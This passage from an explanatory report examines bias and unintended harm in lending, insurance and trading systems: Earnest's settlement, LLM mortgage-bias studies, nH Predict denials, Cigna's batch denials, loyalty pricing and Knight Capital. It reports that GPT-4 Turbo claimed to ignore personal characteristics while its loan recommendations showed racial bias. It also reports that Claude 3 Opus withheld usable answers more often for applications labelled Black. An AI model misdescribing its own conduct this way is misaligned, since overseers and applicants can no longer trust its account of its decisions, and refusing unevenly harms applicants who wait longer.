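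Earnest's model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, a formula that adds up points, and people had chosen its variables and weights. One input was the Cohort Default Rate, a federal figure for how often a college's former students default. An applicant who had never missed a payment could get a worse score because other people from the same college had defaulted. The Massachusetts Attorney General's office alleges that this input was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones, but it doesn't say by how much.

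*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes the case as one about unlawful practices through the use of AI. That description is somewhat overstated for the scorecard, which stopped giving weight to the default rate in September 2017. The case shows that a proxy can cause harm in a simple formula, but it is poor evidence about machine learning.

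One allegation does apply to newer methods. The office says Earnest designed its later model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Such a model predicts what the company would have decided rather than whether borrowers will repay. Like the fraud model in the first section, it can therefore pass its tests while repeating any bias in the old decisions.

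Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, without looking at their ability to repay. That is a different kind of problem, because Earnest wrote the rule and the software applied it as intended.

The office alleges that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, the legal term for disproportionate harm to one group from a neutral policy. Company policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair-lending rules, but the compliance officer never received one. Earnest could probably have found the effect in an afternoon by comparing approvals with and without the default rate. It is not clear from the settlement what prompted the investigation. Earnest's staff had worried in internal chats that colleagues were misapplying manual adjustments to scores, but there is no record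 of anyone questioning the default rate.

Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using the default rate and college rankings. It must test its models every year and after events such as a model update or a credible employee complaint.

### Language models and mortgage applications

A scorecard uses only the fields its designers chose, but a lender can give a language model an entire application, including the applicant's name. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025, first released in 2024) tested whether an applicant's race changes a model's lending decisions. The researchers made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, labelling the applicant Black or white and giving them a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. At each credit score,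 the Black and white versions of an application were identical except for the label, so any consistent difference in the model's answers came from the label.

In further experiments, they replaced the label with names that most Americans perceive as Black or white, or with the city in each state that had the highest or lowest share of Black residents. They also repeated the original test with an added instruction to "use no bias".

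| Information in the prompt | Approval rate for Black applicants or signals | Interest rate for Black applicants or signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race stated | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 points higher |
| Name only | 1.3 points lower | 0.10 points higher |
| City only | No significant difference | 0.06 points higher |
| Race stated, with the instruction to use no bias | No significant difference | 0.14 points higher |

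The gaps were wider for applicants with weaker credit. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points, and a Black borrower with an average-sized loan would pay about $35,700 more in interest over 30 years.

In GPT-4 Turbo, the effect of race on approval was as large as that of a fall of about 120 points in a white applicant's credit score. The equivalent is this large because a 61-point rise in credit score increased the model's approval rate by only 4.3 percentage points, compared with a racial gap of 8.5. The average equivalent across the study's eight models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, was 52 credit score points. All eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, although Meta's two models approved nearly everyone. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus gave a usable answer for only 74% of applications labelled Black and almost all of those labelled white.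 A lender that sent unanswered applications for manual review would have made Black applicants wait longer.

The experiment also shows that the four-fifths rule can miss racial discrimination. GPT-4 Turbo approved about 91% of applications overall, and the 8.5-point gap between white and Black applicants implies approval rates of roughly 95% and 87%. The adverse impact ratio is about 0.91, well above the rule's 0.8 threshold, even though the applications differed only in race.

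Telling the model to use no bias is easy and worked well in this test. Telling it to comply with fair-lending law worked less well, removing about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest rate gap. But both tests used applications that stated the applicant's race, which a lender would rarely include. The study doesn't show whether the instruction to use no bias also works when the model can only infer race from names and cities.

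To see whether the higher rates reflected real risk, the researchers matched 1,000 approved loans to repayment records. In slides on the same study, Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) report that the model recommended rates 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers when it knew their race, after allowing for credit score, debts and the size of the loan relative to the property. Without that information, the gap was 0.06 points and not statistically significant. The data did not show that Black borrowers were more likely to fall behind on payments, but the estimated difference of 1.1 points has a standard error of 4.2, so there could be a sizeable gap in either direction.

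The researchers didn't expect lenders to use these general-purpose models to approve mortgages directly. They found the problem before it affected any real applicant, but they tested models from April 2024, which have long since been replaced.

### Tests on newer models

Later results are mixed. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) gave several language models simulated mortgage applications and found differences in interest rates by race. It measured the average gap and also counted how many applicants' rates changed when only their race was changed. The count is useful because a model that overcharges some Black applicants and undercharges others can have an average gap of zero.

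*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) found no such effect in the decisions of Gemma-3-12B-IT, a small Google model trained to follow instructions. It approved more mortgages as credit scores rose, and its decisions didn't depend on whether the applicant's name was typically Black or white. The study nevertheless reports bias in the model's internal workings. If so, a lender that fine-tunes the model or rewords its prompt should repeat the test, since the earlier result may no longer hold.

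Priest tested a different task, deciding what remedy to offer people who complain about financial firms. Language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote 1,000 real complaints in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, places, levels of education and social positions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini and a third model called Jev then chose the remedies. Complaints in styles meant to suggest older, better-educated or wealthier writers did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point.

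Priest also found that two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Most of that variation came from differences between rewrites and from noise, such as the order in which the prompt listed the options, rather than from the social group a style suggested. An audit that compared only group averages would miss it, although the person who loses out has just as much reason to object. Rewriting every complaint in one plain style removed about 90% of GPT-4o-mini's education and social-position gaps. But it reversed two of Jev's gaps and didn't make individual decisions more stable. A fix that works on one model evidently needs testing again on the next.

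None of these studies covers a leading model of 2026 making loan decisions, so they don't show whether such models have the same gaps as GPT-4 Turbo.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Lenders can usually build many models that predict default about equally well but score individual applicants differently. Some of these models will have smaller disparities between groups than others, so a lender can look for one that does less harm with little loss of accuracy. Lawyers call such a model a less discriminatory alternative.

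The lender starts with its existing model and measures both its accuracy and its adverse impact ratio. It then builds alternatives by removing inputs, changing their weights or adding a penalty for disparity when fitting the model. It compares the models at the same number of approvals, ideally on data it didn't use to build them. Here is an invented example with 1,000 applicants in each group and 1,400 approvals, where the lender again earns £100 on a good loan and loses £900 on a bad one.

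| Model | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Ratio | Defaults | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing | 800 | 600 | 0.75 | 70 | £70,000 |
| Without college data | 775 | 625 | 0.81 | 71 | £69,000 |
| With a heavy penalty for disparity | 730 | 670 | 0.92 | 84 | £56,000 |

Dropping the college data costs the lender £1,000 and raises the ratio above 0.8, which most people would call a reasonable trade. The heavy penalty costs a fifth of the profit, and some of the extra borrowers will default, which harms them as well. There is no obvious point between these two options at which a lender has done enough. If the number of approvals is fixed, each additional loan to group B means one fewer to group A.

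A search can also mislead. If a lender tries 500 models and picks the one with the best ratio, part of its advantage will be luck, and the ratio will probably be worse on next year's applicants. A model that narrows the gap by race might widen the gap by age. If the lender measures accuracy against biased past decisions, as in the allegation about Earnest's later model, a less biased alternative will look less accurate.

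Upstart's report shows why the choice of comparison matters. In a simulation of 2025 applications, its model approved 52% more Black applicants than a "traditional" seven-input model that Upstart had built itself. But it also approved 41% more applicants overall, so the approval rate for Black applicants relative to everyone rose by only about 8% (1.52 ÷ 1.41). The extra approvals are a real benefit, but most of the gain for Black applicants came from the rise in approvals overall. The simulation doesn't show whether another version of Upstart's model would have narrowed the gap between groups further.

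### Why lenders struggle to give the true reason

American lenders must give the applicants they reject the specific main reasons for the decision. This ought to help applicants notice a bad proxy, but the process failed at Earnest. Staff chose reasons from a drop-down menu that at times lacked the educational variables the model used, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. If the real reason wasn't on the list, they picked another one. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When it failed to produce one, the application went to an employee who could not see why the lending model had rejected it.

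A better menu wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because a complex model may have no single main reason. Suppose an applicant has large debts and has just started a new job, and the model predicts the following risks.

| Applicant | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- |
| Small debts, long-held job | 5% |
| Small debts, new job | 6% |
| Large debts, long-held job | 8% |
| Large debts, new job | 14% |

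With a risk cut-off of 10%, the lender refuses the loan. If the calculation starts from the safest applicant and adds the new job first, the job accounts for 1 point of risk and the debts for 8. If it adds the debts first, they account for 3 points and the job for 6. The main reason for the refusal therefore depends on the order of the calculation. One popular method averages over every order, which here gives 5.5 points to the debts and 3.5 to the job. That is a sensible convention, but an applicant whose refusal letter cites only debt wouldn't learn that keeping the old job would also have got them the loan, even with the same debts.

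Even an accurate reason for a refusal may not expose a proxy. An applicant could be told correctly that "insufficient length of residence" lowered their score and have no way to know that it lowers scores mostly for one ethnic group. People who get a loan on poor terms generally receive no explanation, because the federal duty to explain, described in the Apple Card report, covers only refusals.

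Language models can produce fluent reasons for any decision, which may make matters worse. When Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate when evaluating loan applications, it replied that it relied on objective criteria and ignored personal characteristics, but its recommendations in the experiment showed otherwise. A lender therefore can't treat a model's explanation as a record of how it reached the decision. The Earnest settlement takes the safer approach of requiring interpretable lending models and a way to check the accuracy of each reason in every refusal notice.

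### Who is liable for a disparity nobody intended?

The main American law on discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. It forbids disparate treatment, which means treating applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. For decades, Regulation B, which implements the Act, also recognised disparate impact under the name "effects test". A lender could defend a policy with a disproportionate effect by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need.

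On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, published a final rule that removes the effects test from Regulation B. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The bureau received about 64,500 comments, HousingWire reports, but adopted its proposal largely unchanged. By then, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

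The bureau argues that the Act never created disparate-impact liability. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026), the bureau also points out that the Supreme Court has not accepted disparate-impact claims under every anti-discrimination law. A practical argument for the same position is that sound predictors of default often differ between groups, so lenders who fear a lawsuit over any gap in approval rates may start managing those rates by race, which is close to what the law forbids.

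Critics reply that the bureau is discarding settled law. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* cites 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators, as well as the 1977 text of Regulation B, which stated that Congress had intended an effects test. The critics' practical case is strong for models. Nobody at the lender in this section's first example wanted to exclude group B, so a search for intent would find nothing, however many people the model wrongly refused.

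Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether the courts will accept the bureau's reading. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous law, which weakens the authority of both the new rule and the 1977 text.

Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a proxy to keep a group out. None of the three main changes Cooley lists concerns the duty to give reasons for a refusal. In 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. States also have their own laws, and Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest settlement as the latest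 example of state enforcement after federal regulators scaled theirs back. Massachusetts relied partly on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act in that case, so a similar action over loans made after July 2026 would have to rely more on state law. Lenders that operate in Europe have separate duties under the EU AI Act.

The change to a federal standard based on intent also makes it safer for lenders not to test their models for disparities. A lender that tests and finds a disparity creates a record that a state attorney general could later demand. Under the effects test, not knowing about the disparity was still a weak defence, because the disparity itself could make the lender liable.

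## What went wrong in insurance pricing and claims?

Insurers use models to forecast how much care a patient will need, to sort claims and to set renewal prices. Customers have lost cover or paid more as a result, but it is often unclear whether the insurer failed to foresee this or intended it and didn't tell them. Better testing won't prevent results that the insurer intended.

The biggest dispute concerns nH Predict, the care-forecasting tool mentioned in the first section. It involves Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, the American government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer makes more money when it spends less on care.

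### How nH Predict forecasts a stay

After a stroke or a broken hip, a patient may move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for a few weeks of nursing and therapy. naviHealth manages this care for insurers and uses a tool called nH Predict to forecast how long a patient will need it. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020.

The tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar past patients, according to the lawsuit described in *UnitedHealth Group's 'Flawed' AI Model Wrongfully Denies Elderly Patients Post-Acute Care Coverage*. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, says the database holds about six million patients. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, includes a naviHealth document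 that projected a patient admitted in June 2019 would need 16.6 days of care, based on "similar patients". The patient's attorney said naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17.

Suppose ten similar patients stayed for 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 17, 19, 24 and 32 days. A simple model would forecast the average, 16.6 days, for the next patient like them. (naviHealth's own formula may be more elaborate.) That forecast helps a facility plan how many beds it needs, but four of the ten patients stayed longer, one of them almost twice as long. If an insurer had stopped paying after day 17, three of them would have lost a total of 24 days of care.

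The length of past stays is also an imperfect target. Some patients go home because they have recovered and others because their insurer has stopped paying, and a model fitted to both groups does not distinguish between them. If the insurer had cut off any stay that reached 17 days, the average of the ten would have fallen to 14.2 days. A model refitted to these stays would then forecast even less care for the next patient. An independent tester should therefore check whether naviHealth's data include stays that insurers cut short.

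### How a staff target could turn the forecast into a rule

The plaintiffs allege that naviHealth's staff had little freedom to depart from the forecast. Brown (2023), in the Wisconsin Law Journal, describes an alleged target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, or about four hours on a forecast of 16.6 days. She cites internal documents, reviewed by the health news site STAT, in which employees were told they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target.

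If such a target applies to a group's average rather than to each patient, short stays can offset long ones, but staff could still meet it regularly only by influencing when patients leave. For 100 patients whose stays vary as much as those of the ten above, chance will put the actual average more than 1% away from the forecast about four times in five, even if the forecasts are right on average.

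Such a target would also make the forecast look more accurate than it is. If staff send everyone home on roughly the predicted day, predicted and actual stays will match whether or not the patients were ready. A better check would be how many patients had to return to hospital.

UnitedHealth says that medical directors, not AI, make the coverage decisions (Snowbeck, 2026, *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans*). A statement quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) describes the tool as a guide that helps inform providers, families and other caregivers about the care a patient may need. According to the judge's summary, however, the company denied in court that it used nH Predict at all. That denial is hard to reconcile with the statement unless it referred only to using the tool for coverage decisions.

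The reply doesn't settle the allegation about the target. A medical director could sign every denial and still follow the forecast nearly every time, particularly if the staff who prepare the files risk discipline for departing from it. The override rate (the share of forecasts that reviewers changed) would be better evidence than who signed. Even a low rate would need interpretation, because reviewers rarely need to change good forecasts.

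### What the court has decided

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action that began in federal court in Minnesota on 14 November 2023.

Judge John Tunheim allowed part of the case to continue in the main ruling so far, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). A judge has to accept the plaintiffs' factual allegations at that stage, so the ruling does not establish that any of them are true.

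Medicare members normally have to complete a four-level appeals process before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge Tunheim excused them because, if their allegations were true, hardly anyone could finish the process. They alleged that UnitedHealth sent a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that came close to the end.

Tunheim also held that federal Medicare law overrides most of the plaintiffs' state-law claims. The two that survived are for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in a contract. UnitedHealth's insurance documents told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care. The surviving claims therefore depend on whether the company kept its promises, not on how accurately nH Predict forecasts.

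In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer’s Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026) reports that the court refused two other requests, for data on the tool's financial benefits and for documents on incentives for naviHealth staff to use it. The second refusal makes the alleged 1% target harder to check, because documents on incentives would be the most direct evidence about it. The plaintiffs may still learn something from the materials on AI training for employees, which UnitedHealth must provide.

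In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. On 10 August, UnitedHealth asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally bars damages that would in effect change a regulator-approved price. The plaintiffs objected that the request was more than a year late. Their *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that using nH Predict caused members to overpay for their insurance. If the court accepts that theory, it may be able to award damages without determining which denials were wrong, so even a trial might not reveal the tool's error rate.

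UnitedHealth filed a new answer on 4 September. HEALTH CARE un-covered, written later, describes the recent filings as mostly routine and a decision on the class as pending. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit in Kentucky, where a judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue (*Memorandum Opinion & Order*, 2025).

### What the inspector general found

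The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published two reports in June 2026 on Medicare Advantage denials, covering requests that insurers handled in June 2024. The data came from 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86% of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed (2026), a professional association for long-term care medicine.

The requests were for prior authorisation, the insurer's approval that a patient needed before entering a facility. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) brings together the results for three types of facility.

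| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

naviHealth processed half of all the requests for skilled nursing. According to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), it denied 14% of them, compared with 11% where insurers decided for themselves and 9% at other contractors. When patients appealed against naviHealth's denials, the insurers reversed 97%. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to a letter that two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) sent to the company.

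A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. AHIP, the insurers' trade group, told Becker's that the inspector general had ignored the context of denials, such as missing documents (*Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*). A reviewer who refuses an incomplete request and approves it once the records arrive may have been right both times. KFF suggests that an insurer might also concede cases it thinks it decided correctly. If it upholds its own denial, the appeal goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the plan's public star rating.

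The table suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Insurers had the same reason to concede appeals about long-term care hospitals, but they reversed only 36% of those denials. Cost may explain part of the difference, since the average Medicare payment per stay in 2023 was about $43,000 in these hospitals and $16,000 in skilled nursing facilities. Even so, a reversal rate of 95% or more suggests that something is wrong with the first review, whether in the judgement or in the collection of records. Whatever the cause, an initial denial delayed patients' post-acute care by five to six days on average, according to KFF.

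The inspector general's findings are the strongest official evidence in this area, but they concern admission to a facility and are not about nH Predict. The best-known allegations against that tool are about ending payment during a stay. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate subcommittee that nH Predict did not make decisions on admission, although the subcommittee also cited press reports that naviHealth used it for them. In a letter dated 14 July 2026, the senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many notices ending coverage it sent to patients in nursing facilities, how many patients appealed, how many won, and how many of the winners then received another notice. Those numbers would test the plaintiffs' allegations much more directly than the inspector general's findings do.

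### Testing the "90% error rate"

The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth knows its model, nH Predict, has a 90% error rate. BenefitsPRO (2023) reported that the original complaint based this figure on the share of denials that federal administrative law judges reversed. The figure does not come from comparing the model's forecasts with what patients needed. These judges hear the third level of appeal, which few patients reach. The plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal at all.

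Suppose an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 of them (0.2%), and 180 of those appeals (90%) succeed. The insurer then knows of 180 wrong denials, but not how many of the 99,800 denials that nobody appealed were also wrong. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if none of them were, to 99.98%, if all of them were.

| Share of unappealed denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in total | True error rate |
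| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 180 | 0.18% |
| 13% | 13,154 | 13.2% |
| 50% | 50,080 | 50.1% |
| 90% | 90,000 | 90.0% |
| 100% | 99,980 | 99.98% |

The plaintiffs' figure is correct only if patients who appeal are typical of those who don't. They probably aren't, since families with strong cases have more reason to go through several rounds of appeal.

More appeals would help to estimate the error rate, but less than one might expect. At the inspector general's rates for skilled nursing, 100,000 denials would lead to 18,000 appeals and 17,100 reversals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the true error rate would be between 17.1% and 99.1%. The lower limit is now alarmingly high, but the upper limit has barely changed.

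A random sample avoids this problem because it includes denials that nobody challenged. For a 2022 report, the inspector general drew a stratified random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials and 250 payment denials from 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers. Expert reviewers concluded that 13% of the prior authorisation denials and 18% of the payment denials were wrong, according to APTA (2022), the American physical therapists' association. With 250 cases, the 13% has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points.

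A 13% error rate among denials is compatible with a 90% success rate on appeal. If 13,000 of 100,000 denials were wrong and patients appealed 200, a 90% success rate would mean they had appealed 180 of the wrong denials (1.4%) and 20 of the 87,000 right ones (0.02%). Wrongly denied patients would have to be about 60 times as likely to appeal, a large difference but not implausible when an appeal takes so much effort.

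However, the 13% can't simply replace the 90%, because it covers all kinds of care and comes from denials made in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. APTA notes that errors were especially pronounced in a few areas, including stays in post-acute facilities. The error rate for denials that follow nH Predict's forecasts could therefore be well above 13%, but the 90% is not good evidence of how high it is.

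### Why rare appeals leave an insurer without a warning

If each denial saves the insurer $5,000, the 100,000 denials save $500 million and the 180 reversals cost it $900,000. Its accounts would look the same whether 1% or 99% of the unappealed denials were wrong, and a manager who relied on the accounts would conclude that the system was working very well.

Like a lender, an insurer notices wrong approvals more easily than wrong denials. According to the Senate subcommittee's report, the insurer CVS tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it approved too many cases the company thought it should deny. CVS documents labelled these "Mistake" approvals, and during testing they were ten times as common for post-acute care as for hospital admissions. CVS had not intended this behaviour, and caught it during testing because it threatened profits.

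Unlike a refused borrower, a patient whose cover ends leaves some evidence of the decision's effects, such as a later fall or a return to hospital. But the insurer has to look for that evidence and decide whether the denial caused what happened.

UnitedHealthcare did have one warning: "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" in post-acute care, according to an internal email about a January 2023 meeting. Company staff had been discussing whether machine learning could identify the denials that patients were likely to appeal, so that the company could act on them earlier. The stated aim was to make the correct decision at the start, but the Senate staff suspected that the company was more interested in avoiding appeals than in finding wrongful denials generally. The emails do not show that the company built such a tool.

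Such a tool could make the problem harder to see, even if the insurer used it with good intentions. Suppose it predicted which 180 denials would be overturned on appeal, and the insurer approved those requests at once. Those 180 patients would be better off, but only the 20 unsuccessful appeals would remain. The reversal rate would fall from 90% to zero, while the other 99,800 denials would not change. To find its mistakes, the insurer would also need to re-examine a random sample of denials.

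### Did UnitedHealthcare want more denials?

UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year naviHealth managed them. The timing suggests naviHealth contributed to the rise, but other things also changed during the pandemic. The Senate staff didn't show how much of the rise was due to software.

The company knew that automation could increase denials. In 2021, an internal committee considered a different tool, which sorted requests into those the company could approve automatically and those that needed review. According to the minutes, early testing had shortened review times and raised the denial rate, and the extra denials came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the tool the following month.

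That explanation may be true, because a tool that finds relevant evidence can both increase denials and improve decisions. The minutes show that the company foresaw and accepted more denials, but not that it wanted wrongful ones. If the allegation about the 1% target is also true, managers chose to make staff follow the forecast. That part would have been intended, though members could not have learned of it from documents that told them clinicians made the decisions.

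The public learned about the issue in March 2023 from a STAT investigation, and the Senate subcommittee opened its inquiry two months later. Patients and their families had seen individual denials before then, but one family can't tell from its own case that staff have a target. UnitedHealthcare employees were probably the first to see a pattern, since they had noted the reversal rate by January 2023.

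### Cigna's PxDx

Another American insurer, Cigna, is defending a lawsuit over PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The system checks whether Cigna accepts the test or treatment on a claim for the diagnosis given. If not, the claim goes on a list for denial. According to the complaint, as summarised by HEALTH CARE un-covered, the system let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second.

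At that speed, one doctor could deny three million claims in about 21 working weeks. Spending two minutes on each claim would take 100,000 hours, or roughly 50 years of full-time work. If the allegation is accurate, the doctors can't have been reading the files, and their approval added almost nothing to the software's decision.

Hoff (2026) reports that on 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked a federal court in California to certify a class of three million members. They argue that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. Automation may help them, because it's easier to argue that members share the same complaint when a system treated them all alike. Many of the denials may still have been correct, because the policies may not have covered the treatment.

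The allegations against Cigna don't depend on any fault in the code of its tool, a simple list that matches diagnoses with treatments. A missing diagnosis or other mistake in the list would be unintended and easy to correct, but approving denials in bulk is a choice about how to use the list. If Cigna's members believed that a doctor would consider their claims individually, the practice was unadvertised.

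### How a renewal model charges loyal customers more

A pricing model can be accurate, do what its designers asked and still produce results that customers would resent. An insurer usually starts with a risk model, which estimates what a customer's claims will cost. The insurer can then add a model that predicts how likely the customer is to renew at each price.

Suppose two customers each have expected claims of £400 a year. One compares prices every year, and the other has renewed automatically for a decade. The insurer's expected profit from each is the chance of renewal multiplied by the difference between the price and £400.

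| Renewal price | Chance the shopper renews | Expected profit | Chance the loyal customer renews | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £450 | 90% | £45 | 97% | £48.50 |
| £500 | 60% | £60 | 94% | £94 |
| £550 | 30% | £45 | 90% | £135 |
| £600 | 10% | £20 | 84% | £168 |

A system that maximises expected profit charges the shopper £500 and the equally risky loyal customer £600, even if nobody writes a rule that penalises loyalty. The renewal model doesn't need data on how long someone has been a customer, because age, payment method or a lack of online quotes may be a proxy for it. If older people shop around less, they will tend to pay more. Testing the two models' accuracy will not reveal the problem, because both may be very accurate.

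In 2020, the news site The Markup and the magazine Consumer Reports analysed a plan that the American insurer Allstate had filed with Maryland's insurance regulator in 2013. Allstate proposed to move premiums gradually towards its new estimates of drivers' risks. It said its retention model would limit cancellations by customers shocked by sudden increases. The journalists found that drivers who already paid the most would have faced the largest increases, while those who deserved a cut would have received very little of it. The plan never took effect in Maryland.

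Allstate's filing showed how the plan would affect individual customers, so the company had the information to notice that its biggest spenders would be charged more. Possibly nobody there set out to do this, and avoiding sudden increases is a reasonable aim. But the result is difficult to call unintended by the first section's test of whether the firm would have stopped the behaviour had it known beforehand. The result was also technically public, although journalists took about seven years to bring it to wider attention.

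In August 2023, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial firms, sued two subsidiaries of the insurer IAG. ASIC alleged that they had promised home insurance customers loyalty discounts after using a model that set higher premiums for those more likely to renew. IAG denied that its companies had misled anyone.

The table above shows how an insurer can give a loyal customer the promised discount and still charge them more. If the insurer raises the customer's price to £600 and then takes off a 10% loyalty discount, the customer pays £540, which is still £40 more than the shopper pays for the same risk. According to ASIC, the model did what the insurers wanted, and the fault lay in what they told customers.

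Since January 2022, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has required home and motor insurers to offer renewing customers a price no higher than they would offer an equivalent new customer. Insurers can still predict which customers will stay, and they can still raise prices for new and renewing customers alike.

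## How do trading algorithms cause losses or collusion nobody planned?

An ordinary software fault in a trading algorithm can cost its owner a fortune in minutes, as the American firm Knight Capital found in 2012. Algorithms that learn by trial and error can also keep prices favourable to themselves, even though nobody told them to and they never communicate. Most of the evidence for this second behaviour comes from simulations.

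### How old code came back into use at Knight Capital

Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The account below comes from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

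SMARS had a feature called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. From then on, if anything activated the feature, it would send orders without end.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed one. Knight didn't require a second person to check, and nobody noticed. When the programme started, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth.

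While processing only 212 customer orders, the old code made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors were affected too. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made up more than half of all trading.

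The software did not learn from data, but the case still matters for AI trading because the rule Knight broke covers the orders a broker sends to the market, however the broker decides on them. An AI model that picks trades also needs a program like SMARS to send them, and a limit on that program works the same way whether the bad order came from a model or from forgotten code.

### The warnings Knight missed

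The first signs of trouble were 97 emails that an internal system sent to Knight staff between 8:01 that morning and the market open at 9:30. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to a customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control blocked new orders once the position exceeded it. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

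Staff then tried to fix the problem without disconnecting SMARS from the market. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, reaching $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At that rate, an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the orders in under a second. A firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped them in about 40 seconds, and if losses had scaled with the size of the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

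Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the 2012 case, which was the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

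### Why undercutting can stop paying

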